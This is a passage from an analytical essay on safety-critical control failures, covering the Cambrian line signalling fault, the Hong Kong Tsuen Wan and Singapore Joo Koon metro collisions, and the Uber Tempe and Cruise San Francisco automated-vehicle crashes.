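When Ansaldo STS designed the Cambrian system, three European standards governed safety-critical signalling. Each should have exposed the shared thread.

EN 50126 covers safety management over a system's whole life. It requires engineers to log hazards, derive safety requirements from them, and track those requirements until someone has shown that the system meets them. The Cambrian engineers logged the hazard that GEST might fail to apply or display the correct restrictions, and they required the terminal always to agree with both the server and the RBC. But their analysis did not identify that a single thread served both the upload and the display, and RAIB could not establish why they missed this.

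EN 50128, which covers software, relies on a sequence of checked steps because nobody can test every combination of inputs to a complex program. Engineers turn the client's needs into system requirements, then software requirements, then a design and finally code, checking each step against the one before. They then test the code against each level in reverse order.

Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and programmers in Spain worked from them. One system requirement, that the display should update continuously from the restrictions the RBC reported, had no direct counterpart in the software requirements. More seriously, neither document required the display data to travel by a different path from the upload, so the programmers probably did not know that the signallers' check depended on this separation. The validation test for the display did not cover this kind of software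 failure.

The program also lacked adequate defensive programming, meaning code that handles invalid data safely. It could have checked the data in its database before using it, or warned the signallers when an unexpected error occurred.

EN 50129, which covers complete electronic signalling systems and their safety cases, requires designers to look for single faults that could defeat the protection. According to RAIB, separate data paths or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the loss of the restrictions. The 2018 edition of the standard, published too late for this project, says that the integrity of one independent function must not rely on the output of another. The signallers' check relied entirely on output from the server it was supposed to check.

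### A safety argument borrowed from France

GEST never had a generic product safety case, which a supplier normally writes under EN 50129 for a product it intends to use on several railways. The safety case shows that the product meets a stated safety target and under what conditions.

The GEST software came from Spain's Madrid to Lerida high-speed line. Ansaldo STS adapted it for the Cambrian line and for a French high-speed line between the Paris area and Strasbourg. In a document for the Cambrian line, the company argued that the French version met its safety requirements, then analysed only the differences between the French and Cambrian versions. Network Rail countersigned the document, which did not mention that the French design was still unfinished.

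The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an observation in its most serious category because it had seen no independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo STS replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not required a product safety case, and sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system. SNCF had raised five issues about GEST in that review, and SNCF and Ansaldo STS had closed all five. The assessor accepted this and closed its observation.

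The French project then moved the restrictions into non-volatile memory and managed them to SIL 4. On that line, track maintenance staff enter the restrictions at a terminal some distance from the signallers. With volatile memory, the signallers would have had to ask them to check the restrictions and unlock the RBC after every rollover. The project made the change to avoid this inconvenience, but it also removed the hazard that remained in Wales. Neither Network Rail nor the assessor knew about the change.

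Ansaldo STS could have made the same change to the Cambrian RBC even after it entered service. The company told RAIB it had not thought this necessary because the signallers checked the screen.

Hitachi STS has since argued that a product safety case for GEST would have been impossible because it ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB was not persuaded that the documents Ansaldo STS wrote instead were adequate, because they did not identify what integrity the stored restrictions needed after a rollover.

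Network Rail had little experience of ERTMS, so it hired specialists and set up review groups, but it did not ask them or the assessor to examine the GEST requirements critically. The body that certified the system against the European specification did not have to examine GEST in detail either, because the specification did not cover it. GEST was a safety function that was supposed to help reach SIL 4, yet it went through several reviews without anyone checking how its data flowed.

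### How the recovery destroyed evidence

At about 10:11 on 20 October, the technician restarted the RBC and expected the server to reload the restrictions, but it didn't. Resetting the GEST server and then the RBC again made no difference, and several further attempts also failed. By 11:51 the technician had called the supplier's support engineer, and trains were running on spoken and written instructions.

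On the engineer's advice, staff eventually deleted the contents of the server's database and re-entered every restriction. A test train ran slowly over the line while its driver confirmed that the limits appeared on the display. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

The database probably contained the original fault. It stored each restriction twice under the same identity, once with its position in kilometres for the signallers and once with its distance from transponders on the track for the RBC. When a GEST server restarted, the Operation thread matched the two versions. In laboratory tests, the thread found no match and stopped if one identity had become corrupted.

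RAIB reconstructed a likely sequence. An identity in the database became corrupted after 27 September, when a rollover had reloaded the restrictions correctly. The main GEST server then reset and its standby took over, a kind of changeover that also went wrong on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan line. The standby regularly copied the main server's database, so it read the same corrupted entry and its Operation thread stopped. The RBC still held the correct limits in memory and sent them to trains, so nobody would have noticed the fault until the next rollover erased the limits.

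This would also explain why the repeated resets failed. Each one sent the server back to the same corrupted entry, much as the resets on AirAsia 8501 left the cracked solder in place.

Tests that staff improvised that day support the explanation. When they copied the main server's database to the other server and restarted that server, the "unknown exception" message appeared. After staff cleared the main server's database, the main server restarted successfully. Engineers later saw the same message in the laboratory when they restarted a server with a corrupted database.

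Clearing the database also destroyed the best evidence, and new entries overwrote the server's event log before anyone had saved it. The technician and the engineer had no instructions about what to keep. They saved one maintenance log but not the data that could have confirmed the cause, because that data had never been useful before. RAIB therefore treats database corruption as probable, but could not rule out electrical interference, a power fault or a timing problem. The evidence that the Operation thread stopped is stronger, since no other failure the engineers tested matched what staff had found.

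Hitachi STS has since written an instruction for saving such data after a dangerous failure, before anyone restarts the equipment. Network Rail signed it off in February 2021 and ORR accepted it, according to Stewart (2021) in *RAIB Report*. Network Rail had earlier warned that fitting a data logger as a separate project would be slow and costly. The instruction helps, but it depends on staff stopping to save files while trains are waiting.

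### The repair and the current standards

Shortly after the incident, the control centre began requiring staff, after any rollover, to enter every restriction by hand and send out a test train. It later replaced this with a second, deliberate restart, during which staff checked the upload through a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also checked daily that trains were receiving the restrictions. A software update in March 2019 removed the cause of the type of rollover that occurred on 19 October, and a year later Network Rail reported no rollovers of any type since.

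The permanent fix was to give the RBC non-volatile memory for temporary restrictions, as the French project had done. It has been in use since May 2022, more than four and a half years after the incident, and ORR closed the recommendation in March 2024. Tests had shown that the 2017 failure could no longer occur, but Stewart (2024), in *RAIB Report*, explains that testing was not a significant part of the case for the system's integrity, because no amount of conventional testing can guarantee how software will behave. The claim that the system meets SIL 4 rests on its compliance with the development standards, and independent reviewers assessed that compliance. The original safety case also relied on those standards, so the new claim depends on the reviewers having checked more thoroughly this time.

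RAIB found that Network Rail had not effectively checked what its supplier was designing. In response, the British rail industry also produced a standard, RIS-0745, to guide railways that buy safety-critical software.

The three European standards have changed since the Cambrian project:

| Standard | Subject | Edition used for the Cambrian line | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | Reliability and safety over a system's life | 1999 | 2017, amended in 2024 |
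| EN 50128 | Software | 2001 | Replaced by EN 50716 (2023) |
| EN 50129 | Electronic signalling systems and their safety cases | 2003 | 2026 |

EVS's *Railway Applications* (2024), from Estonia's standards body, lists an amendment to each of the two parts of EN 50126. EN 50716 replaced both EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on trains, as the Norwegian edition, NEK's *Railway Applications* (2023), records. Suppliers could keep using EN 50128 until 30 October 2026, according to the Austrian edition, OVE's *Bahnanwendungen* (2024). A draft amendment listed in EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) would clarify EN 50716's treatment of machine learning without changing the standard's basic technical requirements.

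The 2018 revision of EN 50129, which added requirements for reusing existing systems, is the most relevant to the Cambrian failure. The 2026 edition mainly updates the material on safety tests, software tools and cybersecurity. The British edition, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), keeps the 2018 version available until 31 May 2029. The new edition does not necessarily apply to signalling that a railway has already accepted, but it applies to later modifications as far as reasonably practicable. An old system and its newer parts may therefore comply with different editions.

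## The Tsuen Wan line, where a standby computer lacked collision protection

Two empty metro trains collided beside Central station in Hong Kong at 2.44 am on 18 March 2019, during a drill on the Tsuen Wan line's new signalling. Staff had switched off two control computers to practise for a breakdown, and a third had taken over without the data that prevent two trains from using the same crossover at once. Engineers had deliberately withheld these data from the third computer, which was supposed to rebuild them, whereas on the Cambrian line a restart had erased safety data from volatile memory.

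### Train control by radio

Older metro signalling divides the track into fixed sections and allows only one train in each at a time. With communications-based train control, each train reports its position and speed by radio. A computer called a zone controller, similar to the Cambrian line's radio block centre, sends back a limit on how far the train may go. The protected space moves with the train, so trains can run closer together. The MTA's *Modernizing Signals* (2026), a plan by New York's transit authority to convert its whole subway by 2050, compares the change to replacing a paper map with GPS.

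A crossover is a short track that connects two main tracks. Trains can enter it from different directions, so keeping them a safe distance apart is not enough there. The zone controller therefore treats each crossover as a "conflict zone" and records which train is using it.

MTR, Hong Kong's metro operator, ordered the new signalling system for seven lines in 2015 from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales. MTR expected the system to increase capacity by about 10 per cent, according to the Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021).

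### Hot and warm standby

Each of the Tsuen Wan line's two control zones had three zone controller computers, A, B and C. Computer A normally ran the trains. Computer B was a hot standby, synchronised with the active computer and able to take over immediately. Computer C was a warm standby, switched on but holding only part of the data, so it had to rebuild the rest. It was at a different station from the others and had a separate power supply.

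Signalling systems usually have only the first two computers. MTR had asked for computer C so that service could recover quickly if both A and B failed. The contractor had never supplied such an arrangement, and the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing on MTR* (2019), by Hong Kong's railway safety regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), calls it a unique and non-standard design.

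A hot standby copies corrupted data along with good data, as the Cambrian line's standby server probably did. Until mid-2017 the contractor's software passed the full data on to C as well, so one corrupted input could have disabled all three computers. The contract required the design to avoid this, and in July 2017 the contractor changed the software. The active computer still sent data to C every tenth of a second, but left out six types of route information, including conflict zones, points and signals.

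Computer C was supposed to rebuild the conflict-zone data by using a software routine to combine two sources. Its own database held the fixed facts, such as each zone's identity and the number of routes through it. Trackside equipment supplied the changing facts, such as which trains were using the zone.

This was a reasonable precaution against corrupted data from A and B, since fresh information from the track was unlikely to contain the error that had disabled them. But all three computers ran the same software, with a hardware plug to set each one's role, so the design did not protect C against a mistake in that software.

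### The collision

The drill on 18 March was the ninth in just over a month. MTR ran 34 trains to simulate the morning peak. The report by MTR's investigation panel gives the exact times, and the Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019) reproduces it in full.

At about 2:34 am, staff switched off A and then B. Computer C took over, cancelled every route and stopped all the trains, as intended. A traffic controller then had to restart the trains one by one. At 2:41:32 the controller sent a "depart" command to a train at Central's platform 2, and C set a route for it over the crossover towards Admiralty, the next station.

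Another train was waiting to enter Central. At 2:43:53 the controller took the normal step of lifting a restriction on the order in which trains used the platforms, which allowed the computer to send the waiting train to the empty platform 1. Eight seconds later, C set a route for that train over the same crossover, and both trains moved off in automatic mode.

The driver of the incoming train saw the departing train and pressed the emergency stop button, but the incoming train was still moving at 19 km/h when it hit. The departing train was travelling at 31 km/h. The collision damaged three cars of the departing train and derailed the front car of the incoming train. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day, one with a grazed knee. The line between Admiralty and Central stayed closed for two days.

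### The missing check before takeover

The panel found three errors in the 2017 software change:

1. The contractor's internal documents did not record that the active computer would no longer send conflict-zone data to C. As a result, nobody planned a test or safety analysis to check that C still had this protection after taking over.
2. A programming error prevented C from rebuilding the data. EMSD found that the routine for combining the fixed and changing facts never ran.
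3. Nothing in the software stopped C from taking control without the data.

The third error was the most serious, because a check at that point would have made the other two harmless. A standby computer should take control only after confirming that it has complete, current data for every protective function it will perform. Otherwise, it should leave the trains stopped.

Computer C's software could have done a basic version of this check by comparing the conflict zones listed in its database with the rebuilt records and refusing to set a route through any zone without a record. A fuller check would also have confirmed that each record contained information received from the track since the switch-over. Instead, C treated the missing records as if the line had no crossovers.

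Official accounts differ on whether C should have rebuilt the data before the takeover (the government's paper to the Legislative Council) or afterwards (EMSD's report). Either order can be safe if no train moves until the data are complete. There was time for a check, because the switch-over had already stopped every train and the train at platform 2 then waited about seven minutes for its command.

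If C does not take over during passenger service, crowded trains could be stuck in tunnels. MTR wanted C in order to avoid long stoppages. A designer trying to restore service quickly has a reason to let the standby take over as early as possible, so the check has to be a firm condition in the software.

### Why testing missed the error

The error went unnoticed for 20 months. From October 2018 the contractor's safety documents allowed tests of the switch-over to C with any number of trains, and in January 2019 engineers ran 30 trains with C as the standby. The tests of C confirmed that it could take over and keep running trains, but did not check whether it would refuse to set two conflicting routes.

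A simulation of that situation would very probably have revealed the error. After the collision, EMSD and its advisers ran the same software in simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and each time it let both trains onto the crossover.

Hong Kong officials have given inconsistent accounts of whether the contractor had to test for this. EMSD's 2019 report cites an international recommended practice, IEEE 1474.4, under which suppliers should simulate as much as possible before delivery. The consultants EMSD hired also found that the contractor had not complied with the rail software and safety standards in its contract. A year later, according to the Legislative Council's *Minutes of special meeting on Friday, 19 June 2020* (2020), the government told legislators that the simulation tests had met international standards, and that those standards did not require validation of the results for C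 because it was a non-standard design.

### Who was responsible

MTR's panel blamed the contractor, which it found was responsible for deciding what to simulate and for supplying safe software. It also found that the contractor's safety documents had given MTR good reason to go ahead with the drill. Two MTR directors chaired the panel, but it included outside experts, and those from the engineering firm WSP said they would also have allowed the drill.

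EMSD agreed about the cause but objected that the panel had ignored the role of MTR's own project team. EMSD warned in the Hong Kong government's *EMSD announces investigation results on incident of new signalling system testing* that MTR "should avoid over-reliance on the contractor".

The best evidence for EMSD's criticism comes from warnings by MTR's independent safety assessor, the consultancy Arthur D. Little. In October 2018 the assessor reported that weaknesses in the contractor's safety work could lead to an unsafe event. In February 2019, and again 13 days before the collision, it told MTR that it did not believe the system fully met international standards. Engineers had kept finding hidden safety faults in the core software after it was certified, and the assessor considered the risk from these faults unacceptably high.

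Tsang reports in *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash that closed section of Tsuen Wan* that MTR responded by postponing the opening by six months. MTR continued the drills because the assessor's job was to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not for tests with drivers aboard.

In MTR's defence, none of the warnings mentioned crossovers or computer C, and EMSD's experts agreed that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop. They also doubted that an overdue independent review of the software would have found the error. But the assessor was questioning the process that produced the software, and a poor process is likely to leave undiscovered errors. That was a good reason to limit the number of trains in the drills or keep them further apart. MTR had originally planned this drill with four trains.

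One of EMSD's consultants found that people had mistaken a PowerPoint presentation for permission to hold the drills, and that MTR had not shared the assessor's latest findings with the regulator.

### The delayed opening

MTR suspended all train tests of the new system after the collision. The contractor replaced the team that had written the software and agreed to hire an outside software assessor. MTR extended its own safety assessor's work to cover train tests and set up a joint panel with the contractor to manage them. It also promised to upgrade its training simulator in Hong Kong so that it could test more situations. Such simulations had previously been possible only in the contractor's laboratory abroad.

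The most direct change was to leave out computer C. In 2020 MTR and the government decided to open the Tsuen Wan line with only A and B and consider C again later. One legislator proposed abandoning three-computer systems on every line, but the motion failed by three votes to two. Leaving out C removed the takeover that had gone wrong, but it meant accepting that one corrupted input could stop both remaining computers, which on a railway mainly causes delay.

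MTR first aimed to open the system in May 2018. After the collision, it expected to open it in about 2023. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022) reports that the opening was delayed again because the software changes were more complex than expected.

The new signalling system entered service on 15 March 2026. By then every train had run at least 200 kilometres under it during 18 months of tests, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026), and the Island, Kwun Tong and Tseung Kwan O lines will get it next. The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15* reports that MTR temporarily kept the old signalling as a backup. On the first day some trains stopped slightly out of position and drivers had to line them up with the platform doors by hand, according to RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling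 system runs well* (2026).

### Joo Koon, where a train lost its protection in service

Sixteen months before the Hong Kong collision, on 15 November 2017, one train ran into the back of another at Joo Koon station in Singapore. Both were in passenger service under a new Thales radio-based system. Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision* reports that 38 people were injured, including two crew.

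The new system normally surrounds each train with a "bubble" that other trains may not enter. At the time, Singapore was running old and new signalling on different parts of the same line. The first train left its depot with its bubble but lost it when it passed a trackside circuit that was incompatible with the new system. Malay Mail (2017) reports that, from then on, the system registered this six-car train as having only three cars.

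The second train was supposed to stop 10.7 metres behind the first, according to New Straits Times' *Technical glitch caused collision of SMRT trains* (2017). Each car is about 23 metres long. If the system left out the three rear cars, it placed the back of the first train

3 × 23 = 69 metres

too far forward. The second train's stopping point would then have been about 58 metres beyond the real back of the first train. The second train moved forward automatically while the first was still at the platform.

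Singapore's transport minister told parliament that the bubble disappeared only if certain faults happened in a particular order, which Thales had not foreseen (Khaw, 2018, *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). Neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that a train could lose its bubble. If they had known, the second driver could have switched to manual control. As it was, he could not apply the emergency brake in time.

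Thales corrected the software and modified the circuit. Singapore separated the parts of the line that used different signalling until May 2018, when the new system covered the whole line. The country's Land Transport Authority cleared the operator, SMRT, of responsibility.

Two days after the Hong Kong collision, the authority's deputy chief executive described the causes of the two accidents as "completely different" (Chua, 2019, *Causes for Joo Koon station, Hong Kong MTR incidents different*). The faults did differ, since Singapore had no third computer and Hong Kong was not mixing old and new signalling. But in both cases the system lost information it needed to keep trains apart, gave no warning, and went on authorising trains to move. Treating the track as occupied whenever protection data were missing or inconsistent would have prevented both collisions.

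## The Uber crash in Tempe, where emergency braking was held back

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system (ADS) struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a 45 mph (72 km/h) road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. When it registered an emergency, it held back braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had intended. They were relying on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down towards her phone.

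Uber's software discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement several times in about four seconds, whereas the signalling at Joo Koon lost track of part of a train once.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own computers, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

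| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
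| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software starts to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends. An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
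| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the ADS |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | The operator brakes |

The car slowed slightly in the last second and a half because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because of the pedestrian. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it.

### How the software lost her path

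The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from measured movement and only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

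Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored all her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated her as standing still. If the classification then lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. Each reclassification acted as a small reset, and the software reported no error.

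Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. Its operators trained for it and told investigators that they often encountered such pedestrians during tests.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. That version included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

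### The suppressed second

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, or changing the braking rate faster than 5 m/s² per second. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over.

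If the hazard remained after that second, the software calculated whether braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

During the suppressed second the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, an average of 18.7 metres per second, so it travelled 18.7 metres. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 times the force of gravity on that road, or 9.0 m/s². From 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second), its stopping distance with no delay would have been

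19.3² ÷ (2 × 9.0) = 20.7 metres

Based on the recorded speeds, the pedestrian was about 22 metres ahead when the suppression began. Full braking then would just have stopped the car in time, but a delay of 0.1 seconds would have left no margin. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car would have reached her at about 14 mph instead of 39, and she would have had slightly longer to get clear. When the suppression ended, the car was less than 4 metres from her.

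Removing the suppression alone would have achieved much less, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With that limit, the car would have needed more than a second to reach a deceleration of even 7 m/s², and would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph. The lost tracking history contributed more to the crash than the suppression did, because it used up more than four seconds in which ordinary braking would have been enough.

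### Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came with a Volvo system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, gives two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brake module also could not assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands.

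Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on, changing the pedestrian's speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the 17, slowing down gave her time to walk out of the car's path, so it didn't have to stop completely.

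The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling close to the system's upper speed limit of 43 mph for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, got similar results on a test track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The technical conflict was real, but Uber could have solved it. By December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to determine which of the two braking commands took priority. Volvo's emergency braking has stayed on during Uber's tests since then.

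### The case for holding back the brakes

Uber suppressed braking because its software still produced false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These figures only weakly support suppressing the braking, because the NTSB does not say how many of the rear-end collisions followed sudden braking.

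The investigators accepted that briefly suppressing a response could be reasonable in a system under development. They objected to combining this with withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, while Volvo's system was off and only one person was in the car.

After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, and a car at that speed can stop in about a third of the distance it needs at 43 mph. The result therefore does not show that the change would have been safe at the earlier speeds.

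Uber could also have kept the suppression but sounded the alert as soon as the suppression began. A false alert does not cause a rear-end collision, although frequent ones would lead operators to ignore them. The operator heard no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. For the design to work, she had to notice the hazard herself, judge that the car would not respond, and act before the software detected an emergency.

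The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to stop. This estimate seems cautious, because the investigators appear to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered in that time at a steady speed, so the operator could have braked about a second later and still stopped. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

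They also blamed Uber for not guarding against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the ADS driving. Because people watch less carefully as the software improves, the human and the software are not independent safeguards in the sense used for the Cambrian line. In autumn 2017 Uber had also stopped putting a second person in its test cars to record events on a laptop. That person could have noticed both the pedestrian and the phone.

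### How long drivers take to resume control

Most research on takeovers concerns Level 3 systems, which ask the driver to resume control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 43 mph, a car travels about 52 metres in 2.72 seconds, before the driver steers or brakes.

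A minority of drivers take much longer than average. Researchers commonly allow 7 seconds between the request and the automation reaching its limit, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. The studies they compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation. On average, about 6 seconds of that time comes after the driver's first response, because the driver still has to steer or brake out of danger. If the request comes too early, the driver may take it for a false alarm.

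A driver who responds quickly can still crash. *Highly automated driving*, a study from December 2025, found that working memory best predicted whether a driver avoided a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A manufacturer cannot assume that every buyer is strong in all three.

Some cars on the road give far less warning than researchers recommend. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations their steering could not handle. One asked the driver to take control an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other an average of 0.47 seconds.

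### Driver assistance that stops just before a crash

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise, hit emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. Fortune (2022) reports that, on average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. This left drivers almost no time to act, but it does not show that disengaging caused the crashes, since the cars were already about to hit something.

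Many Tesla drivers who crashed could have acted earlier. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed the investigation, examined 109 frontal crashes with enough data to tell how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least 5 seconds. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures cover only crashes, so they do not show how often drivers take over successfully.

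NHTSA also found 55 crashes in which drivers had apparently overridden Autopilot without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the automatic speed control on. The car then drifted out of its lane at speed, and in 43 of the 55 crashes it crashed within 5 seconds. The systems the agency tested from other manufacturers paused their steering while the driver turned the wheel, then resumed it automatically.

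In March 2026 the NTSB concluded its investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. The cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. CNN (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, and that the systems meant to detect distraction had missed drivers' glances away from the road. The NTSB called for better driver monitoring and for federal performance standards for such systems.

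### The rules for the test car

No regulator had to approve Uber's ADS before the company tested it on public roads. The Volvo met the federal safety standards for ordinary cars, and adding the ADS did not change that. Those standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching it off. NHTSA had no safety standards for automated driving. It invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, and Uber published its first one more than seven months after the crash.

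Arizona did not require companies to submit an application if they tested with a person in the car. California required an application and required the operator to actively monitor the vehicle. Four months after the crash, Pennsylvania issued guidance that called for either a second operator or enhanced training for tests above 25 mph. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them, and that Arizona require an application explaining how the developer would deal with inattentive operators.

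The UL 4600 standard sets out how to build a safety case for an automated vehicle. The testing organisation UL and the company Edge Case Research were still developing it when the NTSB reported in 2019. According to the investigators, it focused on production vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, which do not need a person to watch the road, and would not contain comprehensive guidance on testing prototypes. It therefore gave little guidance on using a test operator as the main safeguard.

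Under any standard, a safety case for the Tempe tests would have needed evidence that operators noticed hazards without an alert and responded in time. Uber could have gathered some of this evidence from the cameras that filmed its operators. It rarely reviewed the videos, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

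## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, where pulling over dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi stopped with her underneath, then moved off again within a tenth of a second to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over was the taxi's fallback, meant to get it out of traffic, and nobody was aboard to cancel it.

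### How a driverless car chooses where to stop

An automated driving system that can no longer continue, or whose car has hit something, has three main ways to reach a minimal risk condition:

- **Stop at once in the lane.** This needs little more than working brakes, so it suits a car that has lost most of its sensors or may have hurt someone. But the car blocks the lane, and another vehicle may hit it from behind.
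- **Stop in the lane a little later.** The car can first clear a junction or a level crossing, and drivers behind have more time to react. It must still be able to steer and detect what is ahead.
- **Pull over to the kerb or shoulder.** This takes the car out of traffic. The car also has to find a free space and check for cyclists and other vehicles on the way, possibly with faulty equipment.

When a Cruise car developed a fault, its response depended on how well it could still drive. The engineering firm Exponent described five "degraded states" in a technical review, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In the two mildest states, the car could finish its shift or its current trip. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it had lost part of its main driving system, so it slowed gradually and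 avoided stopping in places such as junctions. In the fifth, it had lost the main system completely and stopped quickly in its lane.

The software had a separate procedure for collisions. It estimated how serious an impact was, based partly on the type of object and which side of the car it had hit. It treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person. The correct response to the impact on 2 October was an emergency stop, because the pedestrian was in front of the car. The software instead registered a side impact, for which the response was to stop in the outermost lane. The distinction has some logic, since a person who hits the side of a car is less likely to end up under it.

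### The crash

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, apparently because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan's driver hit her and later fled. Exponent reconstructed the timing from the robotaxi's recordings.

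| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking. The robotaxi is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
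| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi could have avoided her if its software had commanded braking when she landed in the lane, about half a second earlier than it did. A human driver probably could not have avoided her, because people usually take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect.

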